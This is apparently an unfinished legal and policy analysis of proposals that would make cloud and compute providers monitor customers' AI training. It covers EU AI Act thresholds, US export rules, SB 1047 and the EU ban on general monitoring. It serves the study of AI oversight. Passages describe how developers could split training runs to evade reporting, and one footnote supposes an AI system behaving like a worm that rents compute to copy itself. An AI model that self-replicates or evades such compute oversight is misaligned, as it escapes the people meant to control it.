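# Limits on obliging cloud and compute providers to monitor customers' AI training

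## Rented computing power and the question of who should watch it

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once. Many rent these chips from compute providers, companies that sell access to AI chips and servers, usually over the internet as a cloud service. Some researchers have proposed that compute providers should watch for customers training dangerous models and report them to the authorities.

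In the European Union, a duty to monitor customers' AI training could conflict with a rule that dates from 2000. The rule forbids "general" monitoring duties on internet intermediaries, such as web hosts and broadband companies, but leaves room for "specific" ones. The Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps it. Disputes over the rule have concerned music files and insulting posts, so it is not obvious how it applies to AI data centers.

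### Training runs and the chips behind them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Software feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) single out the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning for particular uses may follow.

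Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step (a "floating-point operation"). For many language models there is a handy approximation: multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then multiply by six. One of the Commission's examples is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

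C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reach. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips ran at half that speed on average, the total is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

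At the same half speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the figure that matters most in EU law. Ten thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks, which is why developers use big clusters.

The chips also have to work as one machine, constantly exchanging data over very fast links, because each adjustment to the parameters draws on results from across the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stated that large training runs required clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one physical location. Those numbers are probably too low for today's largest runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reported that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and that adding more chips had become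 the main cause of that growth.

### Who rents what

A cluster of this size costs a great deal before it earns anything, so renting is common. The usual form is "infrastructure as a service", in which the provider supplies the hardware and the customer decides what to run on it. Using a finished chatbot over the internet is not renting computing power in this sense.

An ordinary cloud customer gets virtual machines, which are slices of hardware that the provider creates and manages with software running beneath the customer's work. A tenant that leases whole machines, known as "bare metal", installs its own operating system, and the provider usually runs little or nothing underneath it. The provider still supplies the building, power, cooling and network, and can measure how heavily the tenant uses them. A laboratory with its own data centre has no outside provider, because the same company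 trains the model and runs the chips.

According to Heim and colleagues, the most advanced AI research in 2024 was happening either inside the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them, as with OpenAI and Microsoft, or Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues wanted any oversight to cover these arrangements too, so that a company could not escape it by labelling its training "internal". That makes sense as policy, but it fits less comfortably with the law on intermediaries, because a company that trains on its own machines is not acting as an intermediary.

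### Why regulators look to the provider

Monitoring through compute providers is attractive partly because there are many possible AI developers but few companies able to host a frontier training run. One provider typically serves several developers. Heim and colleagues compare these providers to banks, which the law already requires to check who their customers are and act against illicit flows of money. They point out that there are far fewer large compute providers than banks.

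Providers also already keep much of the relevant information for billing. They know how many chips a customer had, what type they were and for how long, which gives N, H and L in the formula. Only U, the share of top speed the chips actually reached, requires more information, and a provider that doesn't know U can still calculate a ceiling on the FLOP without opening any customer files. But the provider can't tell from billing records what the chips were used for. The same chips could have spent the same month training a model, serving a chatbot to millions of people or simulating the climate.

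A cloud provider's records would also give regulators a second, independent source of information about a training run. Without one, they have to take the word of the company doing the training. Heim and colleagues argue that such self-reports may be unreliable because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. Heim and colleagues advocate using providers in this way, but they present the idea as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy.

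### The AI Act asks the developer instead

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places the duties for the most powerful models on their developers. It has a chapter on "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter rules apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most capable models, large enough to affect the whole EU market, and able to spread widely.

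Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong in the stricter class, if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, even below the threshold.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer calculating cumulative training compute must count fine-tuning as well as the main run. It must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments that informed its staff but did not contribute to the model. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

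Article 52, in the European Commission's text, also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they allocate chips well in advance. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and impose a fine. Its power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of global annual turnover.

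One trap in the vocabulary is worth flagging. The AI Act's word for the developer is "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A compute provider is somebody else. The guidelines give the example of a developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository: the developer is the "provider", and the company hosting the repository is not. Neither Article 51 nor Article 52 asks anything of the firm that rents out the chips. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, make a similar point about the cloud and model platforms that distribute finished models, which in their view the Act "barely contemplates". (Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of that project.)

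The monitoring proposals aim to close the gap this leaves. Honest developers will notify the Commission, but one who keeps quiet may go unnoticed. A group that trains a model privately and doesn't plan to market it may not have to notify the Commission at all, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The provider's usage records could reveal such a training run, but Erben and colleagues found that the legal authority to obtain those records, or to make cloud companies identify their customers, "remains unclear" under the Act.

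The threshold is in dispute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Any monitoring duty on compute providers that used the AI Act's threshold would therefore cover more customers each year, even if no one decided to expand it.

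### Some EU law, briefly

A *directive* sets a result that every member state must achieve but leaves each to write its own national law to do so. The ban on general monitoring began as Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. *Platform responsibility in the European Union* describes that article as the complement to the rules shielding platforms from liability.

An EU *regulation* applies directly in every member state without a national statute, and a national parliament cannot override it. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are both regulations. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) summarises the latter as laying down common rules for "intermediary services" across the EU.

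The *Charter of Fundamental Rights* lists the rights that bind the EU's lawmakers, and member states when they apply EU law. These rights include privacy, the protection of personal data, free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter ranks above directives and regulations, so a regulation that breaches it is invalid.

The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, is the final interpreter of EU law. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on the AI Act that they are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

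Many of the Court's most important decisions are *preliminary rulings*. A national judge with a real dispute to settle pauses the case, sends the Court a question about EU law, and decides the case once the Court has answered. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* explains that the procedure keeps the interpretation of EU law uniform and lets the Court check whether EU legislation conforms to the treaties and general principles of EU law. The Copenhagen law professor Morten Broberg writes that there is no longer any doubt that such rulings have general significance, though some lawyers once thought that a ruling bound only the courts dealing with that particular case. An answer about one Belgian broadband company can therefore settle what a legislature may ask of others in the same position, although it is hard to decide who is in the same position.

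### The argument in four premises

The current ban is a single sentence, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces from the official text. It rules out any "general obligation to monitor the information" that providers of intermediary services transmit or store. It also rules out any general obligation "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". The case against making compute providers monitor AI training goes like this:

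1. A compute provider is an intermediary service.
2. The duty concerns information that the provider stores or transmits, or it requires a search for illegal activity.
3. The duty is general.
4. No other law displaces the ban.

If all four hold, the duty is unlawful.

The argument is valid, but each of its premises could be false. The Digital Services Act defines an intermediary service as one that transmits, temporarily stores or hosts information supplied by its users. A cloud company certainly stores its customers' files, but it is less clear whether it is still acting as an intermediary when its chips run a customer's month-long training computation. A laboratory using its own data centre does not appear to be an intermediary.

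The premise about information fits some duties better than others. A customer's code and training data are plainly information that the provider stores, while an invoice for 10,000 chips looks more like the provider's own business record.

Lawyers will dispute what makes a monitoring duty "general." A duty that applies only to customers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP would cover very few customers, but it may still be general if the provider has to examine everyone's workloads to find them.

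Article 8 is ordinary legislation, so the EU's lawmakers could make an exception to it by passing a new regulation, but France or Germany could not do so by national statute.

If any one of the four premises is false for a given duty, the Article 8 ban does not cover that duty. The duty may still be unlawful under the Charter, which applies either way, if it intrudes too far on privacy or on the freedom to run a business. The answer can also differ between duties. Checking a customer's identity is very different from reading a customer's code, and all four premises can hold for one but not the other.

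## What proposals would require of compute providers

A government that wants compute providers to "monitor" AI training could mean anything from a check of company registration papers to a reading of the customer's code. Most proposals bundle several tasks together. They are easier to compare, and to test against the law, as five separate duties:

| Duty | What the provider must do | What data it needs |
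|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verify who the customer is and who owns it | Registration papers, owners' identity documents, payment details |
| Usage reporting | Record or report how much compute the customer used | Number and type of chips, hours billed |
| Classification | Infer whether a workload is a large training run | Technical signals, such as the layout of the cluster, traffic between chips and how busy the chips are |
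| Inspection | Examine the customer's code, data or model to judge whether it is dangerous | The files themselves, or tests run on the model |
| Cut-off | Suspend or refuse service on suspicion of a danger or breach | A trigger, such as an official order or a finding under another duty |

Billing records contain much of the information needed for the identity and usage-reporting duties. The classification duty requires a provider to monitor how its machines behave while a customer's job runs, but not to open any files. Only the inspection duty requires access to the customer's own material, which for an AI company may include its most valuable secrets.

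A duty to cut off customers may require hardly any data (a name on a sanctions list could be enough), but it can stop a project worth tens of millions of dollars. A provider that must act on its own suspicion, rather than carry out an official order, also has to judge whether the customer is dangerous.

The burden of any of these duties depends on where the information goes. A provider that keeps records in case an authority asks for them exposes its customers less than one that sends the authority every record unprompted.

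### Know-your-customer checks borrowed from banking

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their largest AI customers, much as banks check their own customers. They wanted to address a gap in US export controls, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips over the internet.

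Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting cloud compute to Chinese customers. They thought American cloud companies would lose market share while China built up its own supply or found access elsewhere. They also thought remote access was easier to control than a chip sale, because a provider can see how much compute a customer is using and switch it off at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled.

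Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of total FLOP, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then two of the leading models. That threshold would have covered a handful of models in 2023. Providers would keep a running total from billed chip-hours and begin the checks before a customer reached the threshold. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since more efficient training could justify lowering it and better defences against misuse could justify raising it.

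A customer near the threshold would give the provider roughly what a company gives a bank when it opens an account. It would supply proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Under the American financial rules that Egan and Heim borrowed, a beneficial owner is someone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the company, or has substantial control over it in some other way. The provider would check these details against official registries and ask, in general terms, what the compute was for.

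The provider would then have to tell the government about customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Some suggested criteria are easy to apply, such as whether the company is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. Others go beyond checking identities and call for judgement, or for data that no application form would contain. They include directors with posts at research institutions in a "country of concern", unclear sources of funding, internet addresses in such a country, and large flows of data to or from it.

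Egan and Heim also wanted providers to monitor use, for instance to notice when a customer that had said it would run a finished model appeared to be training a new one. They suggested doing this from the type of cluster, its network connections and the chip-hours, without access to code or data. The scheme therefore adds a light form of classification to the identity, usage-reporting and cut-off duties, but does not include inspection. Egan and Heim conceded that a customer's statement of purpose is hard to verify. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which aims to make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

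Bank reporting rules also had two problems that could recur with compute. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to stay below the limit, and an AI developer could similarly split a training project among providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to catch this, although US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. The second problem was that regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was poor until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

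A footnote in the proposal raises the possibility that an AI system behaving like a computer worm could try to rent computing power, for example to copy itself. Identity checks would at least require a real legal entity behind each account.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

In 2024 Heim and colleagues went beyond customer checks and proposed four roles for compute providers. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it collects high-level information about who uses its infrastructure and how much. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and certain properties of their work. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access for customers who break the rules. Businesses in other industries have similar duties. Airlines, for example, must keep records on passengers, verify their identities and in some cases refuse to let them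 board.

The securer role has no counterpart among the five duties, since it mainly protects the customer. Record keeping corresponds to usage reporting, although Heim and colleagues treat sending the records to an authority as a separate step. Enforcement matches the cut-off duty, and Heim and colleagues' examples range from refusing compute to an unlicensed developer to disabling a deployed AI system that is spreading like a worm.

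Verification covers the widest range of tasks. It starts with checking the customer's identity and includes confirming that a developer has truthfully reported a training run above a legal threshold. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably confirm this by classifying workloads and counting compute, though they acknowledge that methods for resisting evasion need more work. They also list checking whether a developer followed rules on training data. They accept that a provider can't currently do this, or confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until it does, a law that made providers verify everything on that list would in effect require them to inspect customers' code and data.

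### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, adopted some of these ideas. To carry it out, the US Commerce Department published a proposed rule on malicious cyber activity in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...*. The rule would have applied to American companies that sell infrastructure as a service and, through them, to the foreign companies that resell it.

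One half of the proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to identify the customer's beneficial owners. American customers were exempt, but providers would still have had to do some checking on every customer to establish which were foreign.

The other half of the proposal would have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew of in which a foreign person was training, or could end up training, a certain kind of large AI model. The report would have given the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model's parameters.

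A provider knows or can ask for most of these details. Deciding which models to report is harder. The proposal covered those with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and its examples included tricking people into giving up access, finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation. A general-purpose language model can help with all of these to some degree. An invoice doesn't show how much a particular model would help, and no finished model exists to test when the training run begins.

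If "could be used" is read literally, a provider has two choices. It can report every large training run by a foreign customer, which makes the reference to capabilities pointless, or it can inspect the training data and test the model as it develops. The second choice is the inspection duty, which raises constitutional objections in the United States when a company searches on the government's behalf. It would also require the provider's staff to predict the abilities of a model that its own developers may not yet understand.

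The Commerce Department had a way to spare providers from judging a model's capabilities. The proposal let it publish technical conditions, and any model that met them would automatically count as having the relevant capabilities. The executive order had already set provisional conditions: more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data centre with very fast connections and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. If the department had made those conditions the only test, providers could have counted chips without examining the model. The proposed definition was looser because it also covered models with other "technical parameters of concern".

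The proposal would also have let the department order providers to restrict or close accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or accounts in particular countries, because of malicious cyber activity. The department, not the provider, would have decided when this was warranted.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but left in place Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, on which the identity duty rested. But Microsoft was still asking for mandatory customer screening in December 2026, which suggests that no general duty of this kind had taken effect.

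### California's computing-cluster clause

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, is best known for the safety duties it would have put on AI developers. It also had a clause for anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning a set of machines with very fast connections and a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s.

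The clause would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat these checks each time a returning customer used that much compute, keep its records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

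SB 1047 covered both American and foreign customers, so in that respect it was broader than the federal proposal. It was also easier to apply. An operator can ask whether a customer intends to train a model of a certain size and compare the answer with the customer's chip order, without having to judge what the model might do.

The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The clause didn't say when the operator had to do so.

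Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, puts duties on developers and has no clause on computing clusters.

### The American rule in force since November 2026

For years, American export law did not cover rented computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore lawfully rent chips to a company that would have needed a licence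 to import them.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim final rule, meaning that it applies at once while the government takes comments. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that nobody ever enforced. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

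Under the new control, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre supplying a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. The control applies wherever the data centre is located.

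Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in "total processing performance", or TPP. This is a measure of speed that adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic. For a single chip:

TPP = top speed (in trillions of operations per second) × number of bits in each number

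An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the 12,000,000 threshold. That TPP is consistent with an earlier rule, from January 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200, which has the same top speed, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

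A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of AI training. At half their top speed, the chips would need about ten months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047's cluster clause started at a cluster more than a hundred times as large. The American threshold is set in TPP, which measures how fast the available chips are, while the AI Act's is set in FLOP, which measures how much work they have done. A Chinese company that was a data centre's only customer of this kind and had the use of 700 H100s would stay below the American threshold however long it kept them, but it could pass 10^25 FLOP within a year.

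A provider that divides its chips among several buildings may not avoid the threshold, which applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting on how the rule adds up capacity, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

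Under American export law, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it, is aware of a high probability of it, or deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. This is very close to a duty to identify customers, though legally it is a condition on the movement of chips.

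The checks have to continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to supply compute above the threshold to a company in the restricted group, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that depends on American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", and operators could cite the bureau's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 to contest them.

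All of the rule's requirements depend on who the customer is. The bureau says it is worried about AI that could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage, but a data-centre operator doesn't have to find out whether a customer's model could do either. The rule covers a Chinese company simulating the climate on 1,000 H100s but not an American or European company training a dangerous model on 100,000. The location of a customer's headquarters is a crude proxy for danger, but a provider can look it up without examining the customer's work.

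The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A data centre that relies on this exception needs some basis for believing that the customer is using the chips only for such a system. It could accept the customer's word or examine the workload, but examining it would add some classification of workloads to a rule about customers' identity.

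The effects reach beyond chip exporters. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported in November that Nvidia had warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A compute provider may therefore face scrutiny of its customers from its main supplier as well as from the government.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory screening

At least one large American cloud company, Microsoft, supports such duties. It called for know-your-customer checks in 2023, as Egan and Heim noted at the time, and its president, Brad Smith, renewed the call on 8 December 2026. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Smith wants the US government to require major American cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on their infrastructure and to report potentially questionable behaviour. The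 Chinese newswire 财联社's *微软呼吁美国国会2027年上半年通过全面AI安全立法* (2026) adds that Smith asked Congress to pass broad AI safety legislation in the first half of 2027, including legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities.

Smith linked the screening to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Once such a model is public, its developer has little control over how people use it. But retraining it on a large scale still requires many chips, and the company that rents them out may be the only one still able to ask questions.

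Laws requiring providers to "screen" and "report" could differ widely. Screening customers before they get access means checking their identity. Reporting "questionable behaviour" might only mean telling the authorities about false ownership papers, but it might also mean flagging an unexpected training run, which requires classifying workloads, or a suspicious dataset, which requires inspecting customers' data. Microsoft would bear these duties itself, which makes its support somewhat more credible, but it can also afford a compliance department more easily than a small competitor can.

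### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025 as part of its *AI Continent Action Plan*. The Commission was concerned that Europe had too little computing power, and the Act's main aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan didn't call for cloud companies to monitor what their customers trained. If EU lawmakers wanted to impose such a duty, a law on cloud services would still be a suitable place for it, and for any exception it needed to the ban on general monitoring.

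The American rule also applies to data centres in Europe. A compute provider in Frankfurt that buys advanced Nvidia chips has to know whether its large customers have a Chinese parent company. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act does not obviously exempt the provider, because the article limits what European law may require of intermediaries and does not bind the US Commerce Department.

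## General monitoring: the filtering orders the Court struck down

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bans "general" monitoring obligations. The Court of Justice worked out much of what "general" means before the Act existed, in two Belgian disputes about pirated music. Both concerned the original version of the ban, Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000.

### The two limbs of Article 15

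Article 15 contains the same two prohibitions as Article 8. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, member states may not impose a general duty to monitor information or a general duty to look for "facts or circumstances" indicating illegal activity.

As worded, the first limb applies whatever the reason for the monitoring. It would cover a law that made web hosts scan every photo their customers store, even if the government only wanted statistics. The second limb covers searches for illegality, and its wording isn't limited to files or messages, so a customer's payment patterns could also be "facts or circumstances".

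The ban applies to court orders as well as statutes (Angelopoulos 2021, *YouTube and Cyando, Injunctions against Intermediaries and General Monitoring Obligations*). Both Belgian cases began with a request for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

Article 15's second paragraph allows two narrower duties, so even in 2000 EU law treated identifying customers quite differently from monitoring them. Member states may require providers to tell the authorities promptly about alleged illegal activities by their customers. They may also require hosts to identify, on request, the customers whose information they store.

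The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, add two more qualifications. Under recital 47, the ban does not affect "monitoring obligations in a specific case". Under recital 48, member states may still expect hosts to take reasonable care "to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activities". It is hard to see how a host could detect illegal activities without some monitoring, and the directive doesn't explain how to reconcile this expectation with the ban.

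The European Commission's first draft, from 1998, was more explicit about what it would permit. It made an exception for "targeted, temporary surveillance activities" that judicial authorities required for purposes such as national security or criminal investigation, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)586* (2000). The directive omits those words, and its recital 47 is looser because it covers orders from "national authorities" and not only from judges. But the draft suggests that the Commission had in mind something like a wiretap, aimed at particular suspects for a limited period.

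### Why lawmakers adopted the ban

The ban accompanies three exemptions from liability, in Articles 12 to 14, for companies that transmit, cache or host other people's information. A host, for example, is not liable for illegal files as long as it doesn't know about them and acts quickly once it does. If a government made a host inspect every file, the host would learn about much of the illegal material it held. It would lose the exemption unless it removed that material quickly, and it could face claims over anything its inspectors had seen and misjudged.

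Lawmakers based the exemptions on the view that intermediaries are passive. Recital 42 describes their activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", with neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. Differing national liability rules also made it harder to offer services across borders, and lawmakers did not want to make European industry less competitive. Policymakers doubted that young internet companies could check so much traffic accurately, and they worried that filters would block lawful material. Frosio (2018) calls the ban on general monitoring an "umbrella safeguard" against filtering and policing duties.

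Some of these reasons are weaker now, because the largest compute providers are among the richest companies in the world and are not an infant industry. But the concern about blocking lawful customers applies to cloud companies today much as it did to web hosts in 2000.

### Scarlet Extended and the filter for music

In *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between SABAM, a music-rights society, and Scarlet, an internet access provider. SABAM licenses musical works on behalf of the people who wrote them. Scarlet connected customers to the internet and offered no downloading or file-sharing service of its own.

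In 2004 SABAM concluded that Scarlet's customers were downloading music from its catalogue without paying. They were using peer-to-peer software, which passes files directly between users' computers. SABAM sued Scarlet, arguing that an access provider was best placed to stop them.

A Brussels court found infringement and appointed an expert to investigate whether a filter was feasible, whether it would catch only unlawful sharing, and what it would cost. The expert reported many technical obstacles but could not entirely rule out filtering. In June 2007 the court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to send or receive SABAM's music by peer-to-peer software, with a recurring penalty if it failed. According to *Ruling on the Obligations of Online Intermediaries* (Angelopoulos, 2012), the order meant installing software that recognises works by their digital "fingerprints".

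Scarlet appealed. It argued that filtering would burden its network and would soon fail, because some peer-to-peer programs already stopped outsiders from checking the files' contents. It also argued that it couldn't find SABAM's music without watching everybody's traffic. The appeal court decided to settle the legal question before the technical one, and referred it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

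The Court of Justice described the proposed filter by five features:

1. It would cover all electronic communications passing through Scarlet's services.
2. It would apply indiscriminately to all of Scarlet's customers.
3. It would be preventive.
4. Scarlet alone would pay for it.
5. It would run for an unlimited period.

The Court accepted preventive orders in principle. EU copyright law lets rightsholders seek injunctions against intermediaries over both past and future infringements, but the injunctions must comply with Article 15. Earlier in 2011, in a trade-mark dispute between L'Oréal and eBay, the Court had ruled out making an intermediary actively monitor all the data of each of its customers to prevent any future infringement. It now had to decide whether Scarlet's filter would require this kind of monitoring.

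The Court of Justice broke the filter down into four tasks, which neither side disputed. Scarlet would have to pick out the peer-to-peer traffic from all its customers' communications, find the files in that traffic that contained protected works, decide which of those files customers were sharing unlawfully, and block them.

The first task alone required monitoring all traffic, because a provider can't pick out one kind without examining the rest. The Court concluded that the filter needed "active observation of all electronic communications" on the network. It would therefore oblige Scarlet to "actively monitor all the data relating to each of its customers", which Article 15 prohibited as general monitoring.

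The Court struck down the order even though Scarlet would have had to search only for works in SABAM's catalogue, not for every kind of illegality. The Court reasoned from how much Scarlet had to monitor. It dealt only with the first limb of Article 15, the monitoring of information, and did not say how far the second extends.

### The separate argument from fundamental rights

The Court then assessed the filter under the Charter. When fundamental rights conflict, national authorities and courts must strike a "fair balance" between them. The right to intellectual property supported SABAM's case. The Court accepted that the Charter protects this right but found nothing to suggest that it is "inviolable".

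The Court weighed the protection of intellectual property against Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business. The monitoring had no time limit and was directed at all future infringements, including those of "future works that have not yet been created". Scarlet would have to install "a complicated, costly, permanent computer system at its own expense", which the Court considered a serious infringement of that freedom. It held on that ground alone that the order failed to strike a fair balance.

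The Court also found that the filter would systematically analyse all content and collect the internet addresses of Scarlet's customers who sent unlawful files. Those addresses are personal data because they allow the users "to be precisely identified".

Customers also have a right to receive and impart information, and the filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content". A digital fingerprint can show which song is in a file, but not whether the person sending it is allowed to. Exceptions to copyright differ from one member state to another, some works are in the public domain in some countries, and some authors put their work online for free. A filter that ignored all this would block lawful files. (A compute provider could have similar trouble. Recognising a large training run is one thing, and knowing whether the customer has broken a rule by running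 it is another.)

The Court was firmer about the harm to Scarlet than about the harm to its customers. It found that the filter "would result in a serious infringement" of Scarlet's freedom, but only that it "may also infringe" the customers' rights. *Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases* (Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2012) concluded that privacy and freedom of information had gained little from the two Belgian judgments. The Court's wording gives that conclusion some support, although the Court did include both of the customers' rights in its final conclusion on the balance.

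The Court's Advocate General, Pedro Cruz Villalón, had reasoned differently in April 2011. (An Advocate General gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion before they decide.) SCL's *ISPs, Filtering and File-sharing* (2011) summarised his opinion that such a filter in principle infringes fundamental rights and, to be permissible, would need, among other things, a legal basis that was "accessible, clear and predictable". The Belgian statute fell far short of this, because it only allowed injunctions against intermediaries whose services other people used to infringe copyright, and did not mention filters.

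A national parliament could meet the Advocate General's objection by writing a clearer law. A clearer law would not satisfy Article 15 as the Court reads it, because a duty to watch everyone's communications is general however carefully parliament drafts it.

The fair-balance reasoning is harder to apply to AI than the reasoning on Article 15, because its result depends on which interests are being weighed. In Scarlet's case, the interest in favour of filtering was copyright holders' property. A government trying to stop someone from training a model that could help build weapons would rely on public safety instead, and a court might well accept a heavier burden on providers for that.

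### Netlog, a company that stores files

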